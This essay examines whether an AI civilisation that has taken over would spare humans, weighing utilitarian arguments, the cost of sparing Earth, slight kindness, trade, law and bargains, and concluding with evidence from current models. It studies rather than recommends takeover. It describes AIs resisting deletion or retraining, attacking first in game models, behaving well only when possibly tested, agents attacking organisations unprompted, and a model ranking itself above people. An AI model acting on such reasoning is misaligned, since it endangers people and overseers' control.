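Today's best AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule. At that rate, one digital life would use as much energy as 160 human lives, so a utilitarian AI would prefer the humans. But if chips became ten thousand times more efficient, the energy used by one human life would support 63 digital lives. Keeping 8 billion people alive would then mean giving up about 500 billion equally happy digital lives in each generation.

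Doubt about whether digital minds feel anything makes little difference unless it is very strong. If the AI assigns a probability *p* that they do, the expected number of happy digital lives is 63 × *p*, which is more than one whenever *p* is above about 1.6%. This form of utilitarianism also gives people no extra weight for already existing. Some utilitarians instead count only those who already exist or will exist whatever we do, so for them the chance to create new minds is no reason to let anyone die.

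The AI could build its digital minds elsewhere, since the Sun gives out about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. But a strict utilitarian would want humanity's share too. Bostrom proposed a compromise for the case in which people can still choose the AI's values. It would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium and leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals. The Milky Way is only about one in a hundred billion of the accessible galaxies, but an AI that counted every possible life equally would see reserving it as an enormous waste. *Superintelligence 8* gives 10⁵⁸ emulated lives as a minimum for what the accessible universe could support, which works out to at least 10⁴⁷ for an average galaxy.

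Özkural expects no catastrophe from badly programmed AI, but he concluded that even goals that look benevolent could be seriously dangerous. He was looking for goals that would be good for everyone, not only humans, and his candidates included spreading life and culture, and maximising the number of free minds. An AI with that last goal would have the same reason as the utilitarian to prefer 63 digital minds to one person.

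### Rights and more than one value

Many moral philosophers think this kind of calculation leaves out something essential. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use her organs to save five patients. According to rights-based theories, the visitor has a claim against being killed that benefits to other people cannot outweigh. The case against replacing humans with digital minds is stronger still, because the five patients exist and will die without the organs, while a digital mind that is never created loses nothing. An AI that accepted this reasoning would let people live and leave them the food, water and air they need.

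An AI that respected people's right not to be killed might not leave them much else, since that right does not obviously include a right to a whole planet. Özkural argues that simulations of human brains should have rights. If he is correct, and trillions of digital people come to exist, they could fairly ask why 8 billion biological people should keep the Earth. An AI that took rights seriously might also extend them to chickens, and would then have to stop some everyday human practices, such as killing chickens for food.

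Pluralists hold that there are several basic values and that no single unit measures them all. These may include happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship and the survival of particular languages and ways of life. A second billion similar digital minds might add less value than the first, while the extinction of the species that wrote the *Iliad* would be permanent. The philosopher W. D. Ross also included gratitude among our basic duties, and an AI might owe gratitude to the species that made it. These are good reasons to preserve humanity but weaker reasons to maintain a population of 8 billion, because a few million people might be enough to preserve the languages, and pluralism has no formula for deciding how many are enough.

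Müller and Cannon think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best. But they add that it might come about without harming anyone, and they doubt that "risk" would then be the right word. Dung says that if extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. A believer in rights could answer that people may defend their lives even if the world would be better without them. Most people would probably go further and say that a moral theory that recommends their extinction must be wrong. But anyone who trusts an AI because its moral judgement is better than ours cannot easily say this, since they are supposed to trust its judgement over ours when the two disagree.

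## Whether a small amount of care would protect humans

A completely indifferent AI civilisation would let people die to save a trivial amount of energy. But if the saving is trivial, a civilisation that cared about people only slightly, and about a million other things more, might still choose to spare them. On this argument, people would need only slight concern from the civilisation, not benevolence. The argument depends on how few resources it would take to spare people, and on whether the slight concern would be for people as they are.

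### The price of sunlight

The Sun shines in all directions, so the share of its output that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. With the Earth's radius R and its distance from the Sun d in metres, that is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for the Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Keeping people alive indoors could take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food under lamps would take at least a hundred times as much, which is still very little.

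Some enthusiasts for fast AI development conclude that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) replied by comparing the Sun's output to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire who had about $170 billion. The fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth corresponds to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he is rich. He might spend it on an expensive biscuit, but mainly because he wanted one. Even if he made $77 purchases at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible purchases than that.

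This refutes the claim that size alone will protect people, but not the claim that size and slight concern together would, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate argument. Wealth affects what someone who cares a little will give, since a person with $100 may refuse a request for $77 that a billionaire with the same feelings would grant. Humans are also not an arbitrary thing for an AI to care about, because they built it and much of its training data is about them.

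The civilisation might take the Sun apart instead of enclosing it. Jessica Taylor points out in *On Eating the Sun* (2025) that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and building computers requires mass. A gap in the collectors would then no longer let sunlight reach the Earth, so the civilisation would have to light it artificially. Fusion lamps as bright as sunlight would burn roughly 9 million tonnes of hydrogen a year, from a Sun of 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes. Sparing people would still take a tiny fraction of the civilisation's resources, but it would have to look after them actively.

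### The final share and the early years

For a civilisation that spread across the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars, the sunlight reaching the Earth would be at most a few parts in 10²¹ of its energy supply. Delaying its spread would lose it a far larger share of resources, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and each year roughly one in five billion of the galaxies it could still reach moves permanently out of range. If sparing people delayed it by a month, it would lose about one part in 60 billion. Christiano, replying to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He put the total gain from killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources.

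At the start, however, nearly every mine, factory and power station would be on Earth, so restraint would greatly limit the civilisation's growth. The civilisation in the waste-heat example starts with 20 terawatts and doubles its industry every year. If it chooses to warm the planet by no more than 1 °C, then by the same formula it must stop growing on the ground at about 1,700 terawatts, between its sixth and seventh year. Suppose its industry in space is then 1% as large and also doubles every year. Three years later, the civilisation has about 1,840 terawatts, 87% less than the 13,700 it could have had.

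In the long run this only delays the civilisation. The industry in space needs fewer than seven more doublings to catch up, so the civilisation reaches every later size less than seven years late and loses about one billionth of the reachable galaxies. The delay is shorter if factories on the ground keep building equipment for space. Even without that equipment, the delay would be about two months if industry doubled every nine days.

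A patient civilisation without rivals would hardly notice such a loss. According to Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), the loss would matter to a civilisation that mainly wanted results in the next few years, or to one that could lose a war by being 87% smaller than its enemy. Greenblatt adds that an AI might never get round to saving people. Human organisations are notoriously bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work.

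### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

The longest argument about whether AI would care even slightly took place in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects the main exchanges. Christiano defined "kindness" narrowly, as the share of an agent's resources that it would spend helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. He thought humanity's share was well above a millionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend much more than that on protecting nature, or on honouring gods they don't believe in. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he found it strange to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind.

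One reply is that humans became kind by a series of accidents. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares suggests that people can often tell those who really care about them from those who only want to make a deal, so real caring brought advantages. Yudkowsky has listed about ten such causes, including the exchange of favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano thought the length of the list supported his own side, because if kindness has ten different causes rather than depending on one rare accident, other minds will probably have causes of their own. AI systems, for instance, learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for being kind or at least appearing so.

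He found one opposing argument partly convincing. Evolution shaped people mostly before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer. If kindness is often a handicap in that training, the AI will eventually lose it.

Soares thought that most ways of satisfying the preferences of weak beings would turn out badly for those beings. For example, if an AI gave a baby what it wants, the baby might never grow up. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy every fish's preferences, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. Similarly, people might not survive even if keeping them alive took few resources, because an AI might use those resources for something it likes slightly better.

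Christiano answered that ordinary people consult those they are trying to help. If the creatures hate the proposed help, a kind person tries something else, and respecting their wishes usually means leaving them some control over their own lives. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen, as teenagers might if they could permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy. By the end, though, he had come to give somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans but warp them, instead of killing them.

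Christiano has the stronger case on whether some concern is likely. One example is weak evidence, but it counts against putting the chance near zero. That does not make the concern good for people. One participant asked why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano, who was arguing only against indifference, agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. Another participant loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, yet would not mind a future without any chickens. An AI with that attitude might treat everyone now alive decently and see no reason for there to be another generation.

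### What a little care might preserve

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect an AI's preferences to affect one another, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them. They compare this to people who love nature but might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat animals alive. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave an admittedly speculative example in the exchange with Christiano. A language model might come to care about its own ideal of a human, such as a mind much better than ours at producing internet text, and lose interest in actual people.

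A civilisation might also preserve very few people. According to Redwood Research, keeping the Earth intact takes more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, which takes more than scanning their brains and running the scans as software. A civilisation that cares very little about humans may choose the option that satisfies its concern with the fewest resources. Ten thousand people using energy at today's average rate need only 25 megawatts, much less than a large data centre. Preserving them might be enough to keep the species going, but it would not save the other eight billion people.

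The civilisation might instead serve its own idea of what people should want. It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, steer their development towards its own tastes, or grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The length of such a list is little evidence of how likely its items are. There are thousands of ways to misunderstand a request for tea, and most people still bring tea. An AI able to take over the world would know that people would hate these outcomes. Whether it avoided them would depend on whether it cared about what people themselves say they want or about some picture of them it had formed in training.

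Habryka mainly worried that even the right sort of concern might not survive long reflection. He suspected that he might eventually see no reason to favour beings who are already alive over better ones who could exist. Christiano thought this resembled utilitarianism more than ordinary kindness, and did not believe that most people would give up 99% of their concern for existing beings after thinking it over. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would foresee where its reflection was heading and avoid any result that horrified it. Habryka did not think this would protect people, because the result might horrify them but not the AI.

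### How many people might die

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates how likely these possibilities are. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized almost all power, and that they did not get it through deals with people that they then keep. In that case, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at around 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so his reasoning is more useful than his final estimates.

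He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them for it. He estimates that the motive would fail in about a fifth of those cases, for reasons such as impatience or rivalry. That gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to grow fast, he puts the chance that growth kills a large share of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

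A small motive does much less against other dangers. AIs might kill people during the takeover because that made victory more likely, and failed attempts could kill many more. Provided industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that this fighting would kill a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He also gives a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs positively want to kill people or to change them beyond recognition. Altogether people become extinct in about 25% of cases, and in the rest about 35% of them die:

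0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Most of the disagreement is about the 85% chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people. A commenter on the notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that such concern would come from training at about 1%. The commenter reasoned that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in a useful way, it probably would not have taken over, so a takeover is evidence that the concern is missing. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the calculated chance of protection from 68% to 12%. The commenter is right that failing to make an AI care about people and failing to prevent a takeover go together, but they need not always do so. Conquerors have often spared the people they conquered, and an AI could want power more than it wanted to obey people and still prefer them alive.

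### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build in much more than a trace of concern. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he proposed giving AI systems a "maternal instinct" at a conference in August 2025. According to News-Press NOW, he thinks people could not keep such systems submissive, because they would seek control and could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. They would have to care about people instead. Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Fortune reported that the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

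Strong concern for humans would help in cases where slight concern isn't enough to protect them. A mother doesn't abandon her child because keeping it slows her down, and an AI with a comparable attachment would accept heavy losses in its early years, or even in a war, to keep people safe. Hinton has described this as a goal, but according to Entrepreneur, he said he didn't know how to achieve it technically, and people worry about misaligned AI because it is hard to give an AI a chosen goal.

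In *Mommy Issues*, Harrison Dupré questions whether even humans have a maternal instinct. Mothers' attachment to their babies varies a great deal, and some neglect or kill them. Hinton could drop the word "instinct" and keep the proposal, since he needs only a reliable disposition to care. A more serious problem is that nothing has prepared AI systems to respond to people, whereas babies can influence their mothers because evolution favoured mothers who responded to crying over millions of years. Human mothers also put their own children first, so several AI mothers with different human children might fight each other.

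Hinton has since contrasted AI mothers with AI assistants, remarking that "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026). He meant this as an advantage of the proposal, but humans would also be unable to fire an AI mother that turned out badly. Humanity would also remain the weaker party permanently, unlike children, who grow up.

### Values from human writing

Concern for people might also arise without anyone designing it. Language models learn from human writing, in which the idea of free people getting what they want comes up regularly. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI might pick up this idea as one preference among millions or billions, but they doubt it would. They think humans are probably peculiar in adopting preferences from the ideas around them, perhaps because of peer pressure. An AI that adopted preferences indiscriminately from those ideas would care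 about Hell as much as Heaven.

However, people write about Heaven as desirable and Hell as a place to avoid, and a model that learns these ideas may learn the attitudes too. Human writing also contains revenge tragedies, war propaganda and instructions for torture, which a model has to be able to imitate as well. Training on human text therefore makes a model more likely to have some sort of interest in humans than a mind that had never come across them, but that interest could be friendly, hostile or merely literary.

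### Curiosity and respect for origins

James Lovelock, the English scientist who proposed that living things help to keep the Earth habitable, gave a more hopeful account in *Novacene* (2019). He expected that electronic beings would design themselves and think about ten thousand times faster than people, so watching humans would be rather like watching a garden grow. He thought they would want to preserve the living world because they would need it to help cool the planet as the Sun slowly gets hotter. They could bear more heat than people can, but Lovelock believed that an ocean planet much above 50 °C would become destructive for them too.

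Lovelock's argument rests on the machines' self-interest in keeping Earth cool, and it protects plants and algae better than people, who are currently warming the planet. His temperature limit is also too high to protect humans. In the waste-heat example, eleven degrees of warming would kill people across much of the tropics but leave the average temperature at about 26 °C, far below his danger point. Machines that had moved into space would not need a cool Earth.

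Curiosity might give an AI civilisation a reason to keep humans alive, since they are the only technological species known to have evolved. But it might be satisfied with recordings or a small population for study, and it might experiment on them, much as biologists who are fascinated by mice breed them by the million and dissect them.

Respect for origins would be better for people, because it would apply to the species that built the machines and not to any interesting substitute. Humans feel something like it towards chimpanzees, their closest living relatives, and it has had some effect. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health decided to stop supporting invasive research on chimpanzees and to retire its remaining animals to sanctuaries. But people in Africa kept clearing the forests where wild chimpanzees live.

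## Cooperation out of self-interest: trade, law and bargains

People depend every day on shopkeepers and electricity companies that have no special concern for them. An AI civilisation that didn't care about humans might still treat them well if it gained more by dealing with them than by robbing them. That depends on whether people would have anything the AI civilisation wanted to buy, and on what would stop it from taking those things instead.

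### Trading with someone who is better at everything

A producer can gain from trading with a partner who is worse at every task. Both sides gain if each does the work for which it gives up less of other goods than its partner would, a principle economists call comparative advantage.

Suppose that in a day an AI can produce either 100 engineering designs or 20 machine repairs, and a woman can produce either 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is a hundred times faster at designs and ten times faster at repairs. But the AI gives up 5 designs for each repair it makes, while the woman gives up only half a design. The AI needs 10 repairs a day and she needs one. They agree that she will do one repair for the AI in exchange for two designs.

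| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 repairs, 50 designs | 10 repairs, 53 designs |
| Woman | 1 repair, half a design | 1 repair, 2 designs |

She spends the whole day on repairs, keeps one and trades the other to the AI for two designs. The AI now has to make only nine repairs, which leaves it time for 55 designs, including the two it gives her.

Any price between half a design and five designs would leave both sides better off. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how they divide the gain. An AI that could choose among billions of people looking for work might pay barely more than half a design. The article is more hopeful about present-day professions. Radiologists, for example, may keep the work that needs judgement and context, because the computing power an AI would need for it could diagnose thousands of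 other scans instead.

### When wages do not cover upkeep

So far the woman has owned her land and power supply. Now suppose she has to rent them, and that an AI could use them to produce 4 designs a day. She must then pay at least 4 designs a day in rent to stay alive. She can do this because an AI that gives up 5 designs for every repair it makes itself will pay up to 10 designs for her two repairs.

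Then the AI improves and can make 100 repairs a day. A repair now costs it only one design, so she can earn at most 2 designs a day. She still has a comparative advantage in repairs, and both sides would still gain from a swap, but she can no longer afford to live. Someone who owns nothing can live by working only if

output per day × the price AIs will pay for it ≥ the cost of a day's upkeep.

Horses failed this test in the twentieth century. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull a plough as well as before, but a tractor did the work for less than the cost of their feed.

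Unlike horses, people can own things. A woman who owns the land she lives on needs no wages, and she grows richer if AIs bid up the price of land. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people without capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. Comparative advantage alone doesn't explain how. These people would need a share in someone else's property, through taxes, charity or public ownership of AI companies.

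The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think human labour might keep its value for a long time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), they imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it will hire people to look after its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live, and pay them in something it can spare, such as vaccine formulas. But if it is short of energy, every worker uses up energy it needs, so its best course is to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

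Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But in the waste-heat example, plentiful fusion power makes the Earth too hot for people. A shortage of chips may not last either, since an AI civilisation could build more chip factories, and would then need more energy to run the chips.

### Taking instead of trading

Comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that one party might do better still by killing the other and taking their property. In the example, the AI gains 3 designs a day by trading with the woman while she owns her land. It would gain 4 by taking the land, so it would take it unless the losses from doing so outweighed the extra design a day.

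European colonists bought furs from Native Americans for more than two centuries, and both sides valued the trade, so according to the same discussion, it is wrong to say they traded little. The trade didn't stop the colonists from taking the land once they wanted it more than furs.

### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2023) argued that they are wrong about why humans don't. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks behind walls and mending small cracks. People can't force ants to do this work, and paying them would be cheap. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Grace guessed that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while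 a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

She thinks people don't make this bargain because they can't communicate with ants. They can't explain the job or promise the sugar, and an ant may not remember an agreement it made five minutes ago. If people could tell ants that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, the ants would live and nobody would have to buy poison.

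AI systems and humans can talk to each other, so they don't have this problem. Grace adds that trade would not require people to understand everything an AI thinks, since "go over there and we won't kill you" is a simple idea. But she admits that ants can do many things people can't, whereas people may eventually have no such skills to offer an AI. She wonders whether AI might trade with ants for longer than with people, since it would probably be better than people are at learning to talk to ants.

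Her essay shows that weakness alone doesn't make a creature useless. Small cleaner fish swim safely into the mouths of predators because the predators can't clean their own teeth. But communication doesn't reduce the resources needed to keep humans alive. When people have nothing else to sell, they can still offer to get out of the way, and an AI would pay no more for that than it would spend on removing them.

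### A shared law

If people can't earn a living by working, they will depend on their property, and on AIs respecting it. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this respect matters more than whether AIs share human values. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he argued that people should tolerate robots with many different values, provided the robots obey a law that both sides accept. The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces a passage in which he compared this to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their savings. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law with people as among themselves, people could live comfortably, though not at the centre of events.

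The argument relies on AIs needing property law for their own sake. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson on LessWrong, starts from the view that a powerful creature would take someone's property if

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the owner would produce with it.

Suppose a human estate is worth 100 to an AI, seizing it would cost 5, and the owner's work on it is worth 20 to the AI. Seizing the estate would gain the AI 95, which is more than 20, so it does. But suppose the AI also has property worth 10,000, and the theft weakens other AIs' trust in property rights enough that the AI loses 1% of that, or 100. The theft now costs 105, more than the estate is worth.

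The extra deterrent disappears if AIs can rob people without alarming other AIs. Human legal systems have often protected some groups and not others. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts between white planters quite reliably, while treating the people the planters enslaved as property. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends making such a division harder by having humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and keep the peace through the same institutions. An AI bank that has lent money to a human farmer, for instance, loses money if another AI steals the farm.

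AIs may also need law less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, argues that people benefit from rules because they can't process much information, are prone to favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. AIs with conflicting goals would still need to settle disputes, but they might do so by inspecting each other's code or bargaining case by case, and neither method would necessarily include people.

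Hanson has also pointed out that people already live with "superhuman psychopaths", meaning corporations, and have survived. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, heard the remark from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who added that outside audits help keep companies in check. But corporations need human workers and customers, and human governments can fine them or close them down, whereas an AI civilisation would not face these pressures.

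### Why attack is the default

Salib and Goldstein also take corporations as a model, but they want the law to change before AIs become that powerful. They consider AIs that have goals people don't want, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as capable as humans. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police would help the owner if the AI resisted. The AI therefore expects people to delete or retrain it.

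Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and an AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI. In each cell of their matrix, the AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to attack.

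Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. If an unprovoked attack brought only 2,500, because the war destroyed so much, neither side would want to break a peace that it trusted the other to keep. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest case is a good way to test a remedy, but it gives weaker support to their claim that conflict is the default.

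A right not to be deleted may not be a reliable remedy. People could still make the AI work for them, but would have to leave it something. The AI will obey if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone if they keep more than 3,000. They could split the 5,000 into 3,500 for themselves and 1,500 for the AI, but if there were 4,000 or less to divide, no split would satisfy both sides. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise that people could profit from breaking.

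### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Humans and AIs could then make small contracts that courts can enforce, such as trading an hour of computing power for work on a vaccine. Courts could not enforce a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left after a successful attack.

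In the model, one such exchange is worth 3 to each side, much less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But an attack happens only once, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001. If both expect to trade for longer than that, each does better by not attacking.

This works only if they value the future highly enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains as worth less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true for very small discounts. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ *d*. With a discount of 0.1% per exchange, the total never rises above 3,000, however long trade lasts. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% or the exchanges grow more valuable over time.

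Even with contracts, each side also has to trust the other, because a side that expects an attack should attack first. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, and the AI puts the probability that humans are about to attack at *p*. Trading is then worth 6,000 × (1 − *p*), and attacking is worth 5,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1,000 × *p*. Trading is better only if *p* is below one half. If trade is worth just 5,001, the AI should attack even if *p* is only 0.1%. This is why Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People would be giving up work that they could have had for nothing, which would give the AIs some reason to trust them.

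Studies of human groups offer some evidence that trade brings peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less violence between the two groups, and in an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. None of these cases involves a side that could do entirely without the other.

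Rights might also make an AI rich enough to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves, and would punish attempts to gain that sort of power. They add that if a conflict was coming anyway, delaying it does not make it more likely. This is correct in their model, where an AI without rights is almost certain to attack. But if people could keep control of the AI, or choose not to build it, granting it rights might create an avoidable danger.

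They accept that the scheme would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no effort or loss and had nothing to gain from trade. An AI civilisation that no longer needed human labour might well be in that position. Contracts could still matter earlier, by influencing what sort of civilisation came about and who owned what when it did.

### Bargains while people still have something to offer

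Some AI safety researchers want people to make bargains with AI systems before that point. An AI whose goals differ from its developers' might agree to admit this, to report other AIs that are planning a revolt, or to help with safety research. In return, people could offer it computing power, a promise not to delete it, or a share of the wealth that advanced AI will create.

The price would depend on the AI's chance of winning a revolt and on how far it trusted people. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount, and would be left with nothing if it revolted and failed. It should then accept any share larger than

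chance that a revolt would succeed ÷ chance that people keep their promise.

An AI with a 2% chance of success that completely trusts people would settle for slightly more than 2% of future resources. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to keep their word, it will want more than 4%. If it becomes strong enough to have a 90% chance and still has that doubt, it will want more than 180%, which nobody can offer. An AI with modest goals might accept much less, because a small but safe share could give it nearly everything it wants.

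AIs would have good reasons not to trust people. A company that offers an AI a deal can erase the AI's memory of it. It can also test the AI with thousands of false offers, so a real one may look like another test. A later government might refuse to pay. Companies could improve their credibility by keeping small promises first, or by putting the AI's payment into a trust that they don't control.

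People would have at least as much trouble trusting AIs. An AI trained to sound cooperative will sound that way whether or not it would keep its side of a bargain. Many AI systems also start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, a problem similar to the one Grace describes with ants. Even if one system would keep a promise, its successor might not.

An honest bargain may also fail once the stronger side no longer needs it. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The law eventually had some effect, as the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in 1980, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back.

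As AIs grow more powerful, human promises to them also become less credible. If people expect AIs to overtake them, they have a reason to attack while they can still win, and AIs know this. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could keep some power to hurt AIs, for example through a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips after an AI attack. This might deter an AI that depended on those chips, but not a civilisation that made its own on the Moon.

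The bargain then depends on the AI's own character. A system that valued keeping promises for its own sake would honour the bargain even when it had nothing more to gain. But developers who could reliably give an AI that value could also make it care about people directly. A bargain is still worth trying if honesty turns out to be easier to instil than kindness, or if the AI happens to be honest already.

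### Testers, simulators and other civilisations

Even if humans could neither reward nor punish an AI civilisation, it might worry about someone else who could. An AI that seems to have taken over the world might really be in a test run by its developers, or in a simulation run by a far more advanced civilisation. If it is in a test and mistreats people, the testers may switch it off.

The AI would not need to think such a test likely. Christiano put the gain from killing people at no more than a billionth of an AI's resources. If the AI would lose everything by failing the test, it should spare people whenever it thinks the chance of being tested is above one in a billion.

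However, the AI would also have to consider testers who would switch it off for showing mercy, perhaps because they want an AI ruthless enough to win a war. Kind behaviour is in its interest only if the probability of testers who reward kindness exceeds the probability of testers who punish it by at least that one in a billion. While the AI could still be inside a company's data centre, this seems a reasonable assumption, since developers mostly test for harmful behaviour. Once it had apparently surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could rule out an ordinary laboratory test. Only a far larger civilisation could then be simulating it, and the AI would know very little about what such a civilisation wanted.

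An AI civilisation might also expect to meet others as it spread through space, some of them older and stronger. If those civilisations treated newcomers according to how the newcomers had treated weaker beings, sparing humanity could protect the AI from harsh treatment while using very few of its resources. But the older civilisations would have to care how humanity had been treated and be able to find out. The AI could forge its records, though keeping people alive might be easier than fooling a more intelligent civilisation.

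Bostrom took up this idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He suggested that powerful beings may exist elsewhere, such as advanced civilisations, simulators or gods, whose preferences or agreements set norms for everyone. People might then have both moral and selfish reasons to build AI that respects those norms. Bostrom saw this as a reason for humility and warned against insisting that human norms prevail at any cost. These beings' norms might require strong newcomers to protect the species that made them, or might give human survival little weight.

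## What today's AI systems show about how machines treat people

No AI civilisation exists, so the closest evidence comes from today's AI systems, which developers train, watch and can switch off. Researchers have asked these systems to choose between human and AI interests, and have tested whether they favour AI-written work or protect other AIs. In July 2026, agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real organisations during tests, although nobody had told them to.

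### What a model says a life is worth

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, because models often favour the first option. They then gave each event a utility, a number on a common scale, choosing the numbers that best predicted the answers. Larger models answered more consistently. The largest preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X in fewer than 1% of the sets of three events that the researchers checked.

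To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people and fitted a curve for each group:

utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln *N* + *b*.

By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life at about ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

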